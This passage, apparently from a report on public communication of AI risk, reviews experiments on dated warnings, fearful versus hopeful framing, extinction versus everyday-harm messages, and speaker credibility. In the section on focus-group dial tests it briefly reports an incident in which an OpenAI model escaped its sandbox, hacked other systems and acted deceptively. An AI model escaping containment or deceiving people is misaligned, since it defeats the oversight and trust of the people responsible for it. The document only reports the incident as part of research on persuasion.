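*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reports that most people in opinion polls already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. Those who thought it more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and in some studies people who saw it as affecting faraway places were more willing to support action. These findings challenge advocates' frequent assumption that people ignore climate change because it seems far away. The review also covered 30 studies that tried to change how distant the problem seemed. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), there was very little evidence that this increased climate action. For example, people who watched videos of local effects had much the same intentions as people who watched videos of distant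 ones.

Climate change is an imperfect comparison for AI, because people can see floods and heat waves today. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so a date may have more effect on how close one feels.

### 2026, 2030 or 2060

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang directly tested the effect of dates in warnings about AI. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date set at 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, received no date.

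According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text reported that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), money for retraining, and more funding for AI research.

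The nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, and they did not increase support for a basic income, for limiting automation or for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. In separate comparisons, only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about losing work.

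That last result doesn't establish that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. One date's effect can be statistically significant and another's fall just short, even when the two effects are nearly the same size.

Menon and Zhang's study also could not reliably detect small effects. If its four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. The meta-analysis of temporal framing found an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations, and a simple comparison of two groups of 610 would miss a true difference of that size more than a third of the time. The study's results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from near dates, but much harder to reconcile with a near date transforming public opinion.

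### Why the date made so little difference

Perhaps people did not believe the earliest date. The year 2026 was less than two years away in March 2024, and a teacher might doubt that a machine would be running the classroom by then. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible, but they did not measure how credible people found the forecasts. Disbelief also explains only part of the result. Across all the texts, people were more worried after reading but did not change their minds about policy.

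There is also evidence that many Americans already expected advanced AI soon. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was two years away. For human-level AI it was five years, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the same research. Someone with those expectations would not be shocked by a warning that named 2026 or 2030, and would learn little from it. But experts often use the two terms interchangeably, so the different answers suggest that people had no very firm idea of what they were predicting.

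People's views on policy may have been harder to shift than their worries. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments in which Zhang told people about the threat of automation. This did not make them less opposed to globalization or more supportive of policies to prepare workers. The date can't explain these results, because Zhang did not compare different dates.

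Many people may also have wanted government action before they read a warning. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention, even though people knew little about the technology. A warning can't add much support where most people open to persuasion already agree.

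Alternatively, a short text in a survey may be too weak to change anyone's politics. An advocate might expect more from years of headlines or from direct experience. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, a British experiment with 1,041 working-age adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some participants use generative AI. Those participants did not feel more at risk and came to like the technology more, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policies. Menon and Zhang had raised concern without changing policy views, whereas this experiment changed policy views without raising concern. Neither result fits the idea that people support protective policies because they feel threatened, and that a nearer date will therefore increase support.

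The subject of the warning may matter most. The texts were about losing work, which governments can address afterwards through benefits and retraining. Nothing can be done after an extinction, so the timing of action should matter much more to someone who fears one. But people may also find extinction harder to believe in than unemployment, and a near date could then make the whole warning seem absurd. Menon and Zhang's study can't show which effect would be stronger. Advocates who cite it against dated warnings of catastrophe are relying on an analogy, which the climate studies make more plausible.

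### Dates that encourage a race

Someone who believes powerful AI is coming soon may not want to slow it down. Some people in AI safety worry that short timelines will attract investors and governments instead of alarming them. Investors can read a capability date as the time when a very valuable product may go on sale, and governments can read it as the time when a rival may gain a decisive advantage. Listeners who accept that powerful AI is coming soon will want a slowdown only if they also accept that it is dangerous. Otherwise, they have good reason to try to build it first.

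Even a listener who accepts both the warning and the date may decide to race. An official who thinks dangerous AI is three years away and a treaty would take nine will see the treaty as useless, and may decide that the best protection left is for their own country to build the technology first, more carefully than a rival would. Witte would call this danger control, because the official is acting on the threat in the only way that seems likely to work. Doubts about a treaty that leave a voter passive could therefore lead a government to speed up AI development.

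Near dates and calls to race sometimes appear together. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the founder of an investment firm focused on AI, published *Situational Awareness*. In this series of essays, he argued that artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. But American officials already saw China as a technological rival, so these cases don't show how much the near date added to the calls to race.

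The evidence about investors is anecdotal. One researcher who had published a forecast of short timelines noticed no jump in chipmaker Nvidia's share price afterwards, though the effect of a single forecast would be hard to detect. In this researcher's experience, venture capitalists who believed in short timelines tended to fund start-ups that build on existing models, because few could afford to invest in the leading AI companies. Executives at AI companies also predict short timelines, so investors would hear about near dates even if every safety advocate stopped mentioning them.

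A near date can also lead people to ask for a way to slow AI down. Amodei, who had expected AI to surpass almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, signed the July 2026 request for a way to pace its development, but Anthropic kept building more powerful models.

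## What experiments with AI risk messages have found

Menon and Zhang varied the date in a warning about AI. Other researchers have varied the tone, the subject or the supporting evidence, usually in online surveys that take less than an hour. Several of these researchers are advocates who want to know which message works best, which is easier to find out than whether a message changes what people do or what they think of the person who gave it.

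### Fear, hope and the remedy

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article, all of which said that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of them. Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, helped pay for the study.

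The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. The fearful article increased the share of people who gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale from 2% to 9%, or from about 6 people to 27 if the groups were equal in size. Participants' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe within five or ten years followed the same order.

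All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

Part of this fits the EPPM. Readers of the hopeful article were more confident that regulation would work, and the student attributed some of their support to that belief. The EPPM calls this belief response efficacy, and it was the kind of efficacy information that made a difference in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

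The results for the fearful article fit Witte's model less well. The model predicts that people who are frightened and see no remedy will deny or avoid the danger, but these readers became more favorable to regulation than the control group. A defender of the model could answer that the survey supplied a remedy by asking about a regulator or a pause. Agreeing with a proposal in a survey also takes little effort, so it hardly tests self-efficacy.

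Readers also found the fearful article less credible, and the student concluded that this limited its effect on perceived risk. Witte might count some of the disbelief as denial, but the article was one-sided, and readers may have noticed. The article made readers more worried but less trusting of it, which is the trade-off advocates argue about.

The student wrote all three articles, one for each tone, so they may have differed in ways other than tone. The student also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The explanations are less secure than the comparisons between groups, because the student could randomly assign articles but not fear or judgments of credibility.

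A warning may also reduce people's confidence in a remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little or no effect. To check that a single reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 100 Americans excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons, "with the clock ticking".

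The 97 people who passed a reading test afterward had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the answers about testing were 37 times more likely. These figures measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

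The result on testing is also uncertain. The questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the shift may come from the questions. If the result holds, it is an example of the problem with the invented warning in the second section, where the sentences that established the danger also cast doubt on the remedies. Oddly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether these readers became more afraid of losing control of AI.

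### How much one warning changes

Some of the most encouraging results come from the weakest studies. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* called for a mass movement on AI safety and reported a pilot study of four short texts. After about three minutes, 79% of the 100 participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they had become more supportive of regulation. But 20 of them were Wilson's friends and relatives, and the study had no control group. The survey offered three ways to answer "more concerned" and only one to answer "less concerned".

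The four texts did not differ significantly in how much they shifted readers' concern. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3. An explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally scored lowest, at 1.24.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a larger experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI harms. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable victims increased it more than those about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A claim that AI may kill everyone by 2030 identifies no particular victim. Advocates could make it more vivid with a detailed story, but the story would add steps that may turn out wrong.

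Live events may also persuade people. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University. Nate Soares gave the talk, which was based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he was measuring the success of his own argument. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

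The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the talk, and 61% of the 89 people who answered both surveys did not change their estimate. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the talk's effect because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by only one.

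Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These groups are very small, and everyone in them had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to report more concern after listening to the speaker for an hour.

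Greg Kestin, who moderated the discussion, put counterarguments to Soares, and the audience still became more worried on average. Counterarguments had a larger effect in four informal polls by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. A reader of the results remarked that adding counterarguments to AI Impacts' texts had reversed the effect. Soares, unlike a printed text, could answer each objection on the spot. Outside an experiment, people who hear a warning about AI will often hear a skeptic as well, so warnings are probably less persuasive than one-sided tests suggest.

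In two experiments, each with about 40 Americans, a researcher tried to increase support for international cooperation on advanced AI. One experiment put participants in the role of a president deciding whether to attack China after a breakthrough in AI. Neither experiment significantly changed attitudes, but with so few participants, only a large effect would have been detectable.

### Whether extinction crowds out everyday harms

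Critics of AI risk advocacy often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, advocates who warn of extinction could lose the trust of people who work on those harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before they collected the data.

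Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about existential threats, another's about immediate harms, and the third's about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the prose similar across groups.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). If the headlines also distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

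| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 |
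| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is clearly more than chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would have looked significant even if the headlines had no effect, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The one decrease, which would have supported the critics, narrowly missed significance after this adjustment and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

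Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported a finding that helps people whom Hoes does not seem to favor. In announcing it on social media, Hoes contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but takes it as a sign that any bias the researchers had ran against their result.

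Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is surprising, because someone who took human extinction literally would presumably rate its impact far above that of misinformation. Perhaps participants did not take it literally, or perhaps they gave every serious harm a high score and had little room left on the scale to rate extinction higher.

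Warnings about extinction could still distract institutions from more immediate harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if newspaper readers can worry about both dangers at once, a committee that discusses extinction for an afternoon has less time for biased hiring software.

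### Extinction against jobs and children

When people have to choose between messages, those about extinction do badly. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

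The theme of jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and existential risk scored lowest. The paper's summary describes existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but the detailed results show that it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it separates ones that would get similar marks out of ten. But it measures the messages only against each other, so the scores would look the same even if the extinction messages had persuaded many people or the jobs messages very few. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could change a theme's average a lot. An odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero.

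In Menon and Zhang's experiment, warnings of job loss increased worry without changing views on policy, which is a reason for caution about the best-ranked theme. Similarly, people in focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore find the theme compelling but deal with the risk on their own.

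Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for extinction partly to how diffuse and distant it seems. If so, giving a near date might help, but they did not test one. They also suggest that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, which would make a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

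Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risk, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But they also argue for campaigning on everyday harms, and the test results support that strategy.

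Trippenbach and colleagues also give some reason to doubt the sharp fall in concern about losing control of AI that a LessWrong post attributed to a Seismic survey. They cite Seismic's June 2025 survey among polls in which such concern was holding steady at around 60%. The fall may have come later, or the questions may have differed.

Messages about extinction get more support when people judge them on their own. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of the public agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, mentioned by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Campaigners can't answer that objection just by making extinction more frightening.

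Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws against everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic ones. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide could lead legislators to require safety testing and independent audits, which would also help against larger dangers. But legislators could also stop at age limits. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that worries about jobs and surveillance may lead people to worry about the larger risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that such worries don't mean people "don't believe in Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

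### Company leaders and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares two ways of making a catastrophe seem plausible. The research firm held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious did not name its client or give the number of participants. It was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, which suggests that its client wanted such rules.

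The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

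An incident has an advantage over a forecast because it has already happened. Campaigners can exaggerate it, but no deadline can pass and prove them wrong. The comparison between the rounds is rough, however, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. Any of these changes, or a different set of participants, could have caused the improvement.

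Participants in July supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. These doubts are about response efficacy, meaning whether the proposed measures would work, and a scarier warning would not resolve them.

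Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side of the debate, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food production and the economy. Optimism was more persuasive on a narrower subject, AI's effects on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) described these effects as either positive or negative to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. A single positive message made people more hopeful about the effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

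### What people think weeks or years later

Most of these tests measured opinions within about an hour of the message. Hovland and Weiss found that the effect of distrusting a source can fade within weeks, so an AI warning that people dismiss at first might still influence them later. The effect of an alarming warning might also wear off soon. People outside a laboratory hear many warnings from many speakers, which may make them more convinced or more weary.

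Few of the tests measured action. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but they based their conclusion about distraction on ratings. The Oxford student asked whether people intended to read or talk about AI risks in the next six months. Both the fearful and the hopeful articles slightly increased those intentions, but nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

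Trust in the speaker received even less attention. The Oxford student asked whether the article was credible, not whether its writer was competent and sincere. Two German experiments found that writing about AI as progress instead of risk can increase trust in AI, but they did not measure trust in the writer. Even if a message raised concern, these studies would not show whether people would listen to a second warning from the same advocate.

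None of the experiments measured reactions to a dated warning after its date had passed. Researchers could study this without waiting years by having one group read about a scientist who warned in 2023 that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2025, and another group read that the same scientist gave a 10% chance of one by then. Both groups could then rate the scientist's competence and honesty, and say how seriously they would take a new warning. However, participants would be judging a stranger in a story, and people may be harsher on someone who frightened them personally.

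## How a speaker's confidence, motives and conduct affect belief

Until the predicted date arrives, listeners cannot check a warning against events. They can only judge the person who gives it, by how confident that person sounds, what they stand to gain, and whether they act as if they believe it. Psychologists have studied how people make these judgments about eyewitnesses, statisticians and climate scientists.

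### Confidence before anyone can check

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It often works because people who know a subject well are usually surer of what they say, but someone who knows little can sound just as sure.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) examined what happens when a confident speaker makes a mistake. In one experiment, described in The Psychologist, people at first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. From similar experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility depends on whether speakers were justified in believing what they said.

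Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what people do when they can't easily find out who was right. The participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and accurate guesses improved their chances of winning a prize. After each guess, a fictional adviser named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be correct. Some advisers were very confident and others were not, and each was either right every time or wrong every time. In the second of two experiments, with 377 people, some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and the rest could pay to find out. Those who did not have to pay gave these average ratings of the adviser's credibility, where a higher number is better:

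| What participants learned about the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence hurt advisers who had been wrong, helped those whose record nobody knew, and made no clear difference to those who had been right. Participants who got no feedback moved their guesses about 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's answer, compared with 60% for an unconfident one, and confidence helped wrong advisers as much as right ones. People also checked confident advisers less. When feedback cost one ticket in the prize lottery, 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser.

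A forecast for 2030 resembles the version without feedback, since nobody can buy the answer. An advocate who states flatly that AI will kill everyone by 2030 may therefore win more belief, for now, than one who gives it a 10% chance. However, people who follow AI news hear confident speakers on both sides, so confidence alone can't tell them whom to believe. Being 95% sure of a stranger's weight is also fairly ordinary, whereas listeners may think nobody could be justified in being 95% sure of human extinction by a given year. The confident witness lost credibility over a detail unrelated to the accident, and a confident advocate could similarly lose credibility by getting some smaller matter wrong long before 2030.

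### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Advocates who want to be honest about a forecast may worry that listeners will mistake their doubt for ignorance. How much trust they lose seems to depend on how they express that doubt.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a short text about a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. One group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the estimate was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The small drop for the range may be due to chance.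 The range did not reduce trust in the report's writers. The vague statement reduced it from 4.55 to 4.19, but this drop did not recur in the second experiment. AI Impacts concluded from the study that it is fine to express uncertainty to the public in numbers.

People might be more or less forgiving of uncertainty about the future than about a present fact such as unemployment, so Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) included a forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they showed 2,309 British adults either the current number of daily deaths from COVID-19 or a prediction of 591 a day for the following week. Adding a range (371 to 1,081 for the prediction) did not reduce trust in the number or its source in either case, though the prediction looked only a week ahead. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number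 but not in its source.

Climate science is a closer comparison to AI forecasting, because its predictions also extend over decades. For *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues gave 1,174 Americans a prediction that the sea would rise about 4 feet over the next 100 years. Some also read a worst case, and others read both a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot. According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), giving both extremes increased the share of people who reported high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Giving only the worst case did not increase trust.

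AI warnings often give only the worst case. The phrase "as early as 2028" gives the early end of a forecast's range and omits the late end. The hypothetical forecaster from the first section could instead give a median of 2031 and an 80% chance that the AI arrives between 2028 and 2045.

Howe and colleagues also told half of the participants that storm surges could worsen the damage in unpredictable ways. This statement canceled the benefit of giving both extremes, and high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who read only the single figure. AI advocates can hardly avoid such statements, because the unpredictability of advanced AI is part of why they fear it.

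Disagreement among experts seems to do more harm than giving a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Ranges and probabilities either helped the message or made no difference. Disagreement never helped, and it accounted for most of the cases in which uncertainty reduced belief or credibility. Advocates can choose how to phrase their own forecasts, but they can't stop other experts from dismissing them. A journalist who quotes a believer and a skeptic side by side exposes readers to that disagreement.

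A newer review, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), is less favorable to ranges. It combined the results of 43 articles and found that ranges and probabilities slightly worsened people's attitudes (*d* = −0.15), as did disagreement (*d* = −0.12), but neither affected credibility. The reviews may differ because Gustafson and Rice counted which experiments had statistically significant results, and a single experiment can easily miss an effect this small. If the newer figures are right, an advocate who gives a range keeps the audience's trust but persuades it slightly less.

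Opposite reactions can also average out to no change. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental health risks in which a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people and dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%, depending on the study.

The ranges in these experiments were also narrower than those in AI forecasts. A listener could reasonably hear Ord's range of 3 to 100 years as "I don't know." Statisticians also calculate their ranges from data, while many AI forecasters rely on judgment. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complained that nobody seemed curious about how Evan Hubinger had estimated the chance of extinction. The number seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". If credibility depends on whether a belief is justified,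 as MacCoun and colleagues concluded, an advocate who gives a probability should also explain how they reached it.

### Why testimony against interest persuades

Listeners also ask why someone is warning them. A warning that benefits the speaker whether or not it is true is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Sincere belief becomes a more likely explanation if the speaker loses money or friends by giving the warning.

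Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker sincerely fears an AI catastrophe. An executive who gains from alarm might issue a warning 90% of the time if sincere and 60% of the time if not. By Bayes' rule, hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate that the executive is sincere only to 60%. An employee who would have to give up a well-paid job to speak out might do so 10% of the time if sincere and 1% if not. If the employee resigns and issues the same warning, the estimate should rise to about 91%, even though most sincere employees in the example never resign.

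Experiments on other subjects suggest that people do think somewhat like this. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists tended to lose credibility when they stated their values publicly. But it also found some evidence that people's views depended on whether the scientists' conclusions went against those values. An AI researcher who wants the technology to succeed and still calls it dangerous may therefore be more convincing than a longtime critic of the industry.

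Speakers seem to understand this too. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), people made joint investments under a leader who knew more than the others about the likely returns and often stood to gain more from investing. Leaders sometimes protected their credibility by holding back advice to invest that might have made them money. An AI company's chief executive could do something similar by postponing a profitable product, since listeners have less reason to believe a warning that comes without such a sacrifice.

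### The charge that talk of doom is marketing

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, called for slower AI development because of the risk to humanity. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asked whether this was hype to attract investment, but did not try to settle what the executives believed. Lennard mainly argued that by talking about extinction they can avoid discussing the harms AI already causes, at a time when opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms is growing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that such talk does not distract newspaper readers from those harms, but it could still benefit the companies.

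Ball argued that alarm can work as salesmanship, because a technology that could wipe out civilization must be very powerful. But Ball also thought that many people who raise the alarm are sincere, including Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off the September warnings. In a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball wrote that the technology companies had cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations most people can't understand, and had apparently come to believe it themselves.

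The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, also thinks many insiders are sincere. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that a decade of such warnings had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to the warnings by putting in billions more.

Critics have also made the same charge against people outside the companies. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that people in AI have an incentive to exaggerate how soon it will arrive, because near dates attract funding and attention. Nonprofits that study AI risk have this incentive too, even though they sell no product, because foundations are more likely to fund urgent work than work that can wait 30 years.

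Critics who make this charge often aren't accusing anyone of lying. People can sincerely believe something they also profit from, and their funders may have selected them because they believe it. The charge is hard to refute because proving that someone is sincere wouldn't rule out that the companies profit from the alarm.

It is also hard to show that they do profit, because investors were putting huge sums into AI anyway. Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings, whereas marketing is supposed to raise them. Stocks fall for many reasons, but investors who hear that a product may kill everyone might expect governments to restrict it.

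Warnings that AI will be dangerous by a specific date soon are more open to the charge that they are hype meant to attract investors than warnings that it will be dangerous eventually, because a near date gives investors a reason to hurry.

### Resignations and lost income

Defenders of the warnings reply that some people have made sacrifices to give them. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that most people wouldn't take unless they meant it. Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares in it as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former employees had earned, but the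 signal depends on what he expected when he refused.

Some insiders' statements would also make poor advertising. Coxon denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt" and wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, they are understating their alarm in public, whereas a marketing campaign would exaggerate it. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, added that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human values and was not clearly on track to have one.

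A resignation is weaker evidence if the person resigning gains from it. Someone who leaves an AI company with a public warning may become famous, and someone who has already earned a fortune there loses little by leaving. Outsiders rarely know how much money is involved. Opponents can also suggest a hidden motive, as in a campaign that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus objected to that campaign despite rejecting Coxon's prediction.

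The reply also gives little reason to think executives are sincere, because a former employee's sacrifice is evidence only of what that employee believes. When the head of an AI company warns of catastrophe and goes on building more powerful models, the warning involves almost no sacrifice, and a listener has no good way to tell whether it is sincere or a sales pitch.

Even proof that a speaker is sincere would not show that the speaker is right. Marcus thought that Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, could testify to what people there believe. But he thought AI researchers had no special knowledge of other things that human extinction depends on, such as how wars work. Ball went further and argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That could be true if AI companies mainly attract people who already expect AI to transform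 the world. However, insiders' knowledge of unreleased models is relevant to predicting when AI will reach a given capability, even if it reveals little about whether AI would kill anyone.

### Calm people who expect a catastrophe

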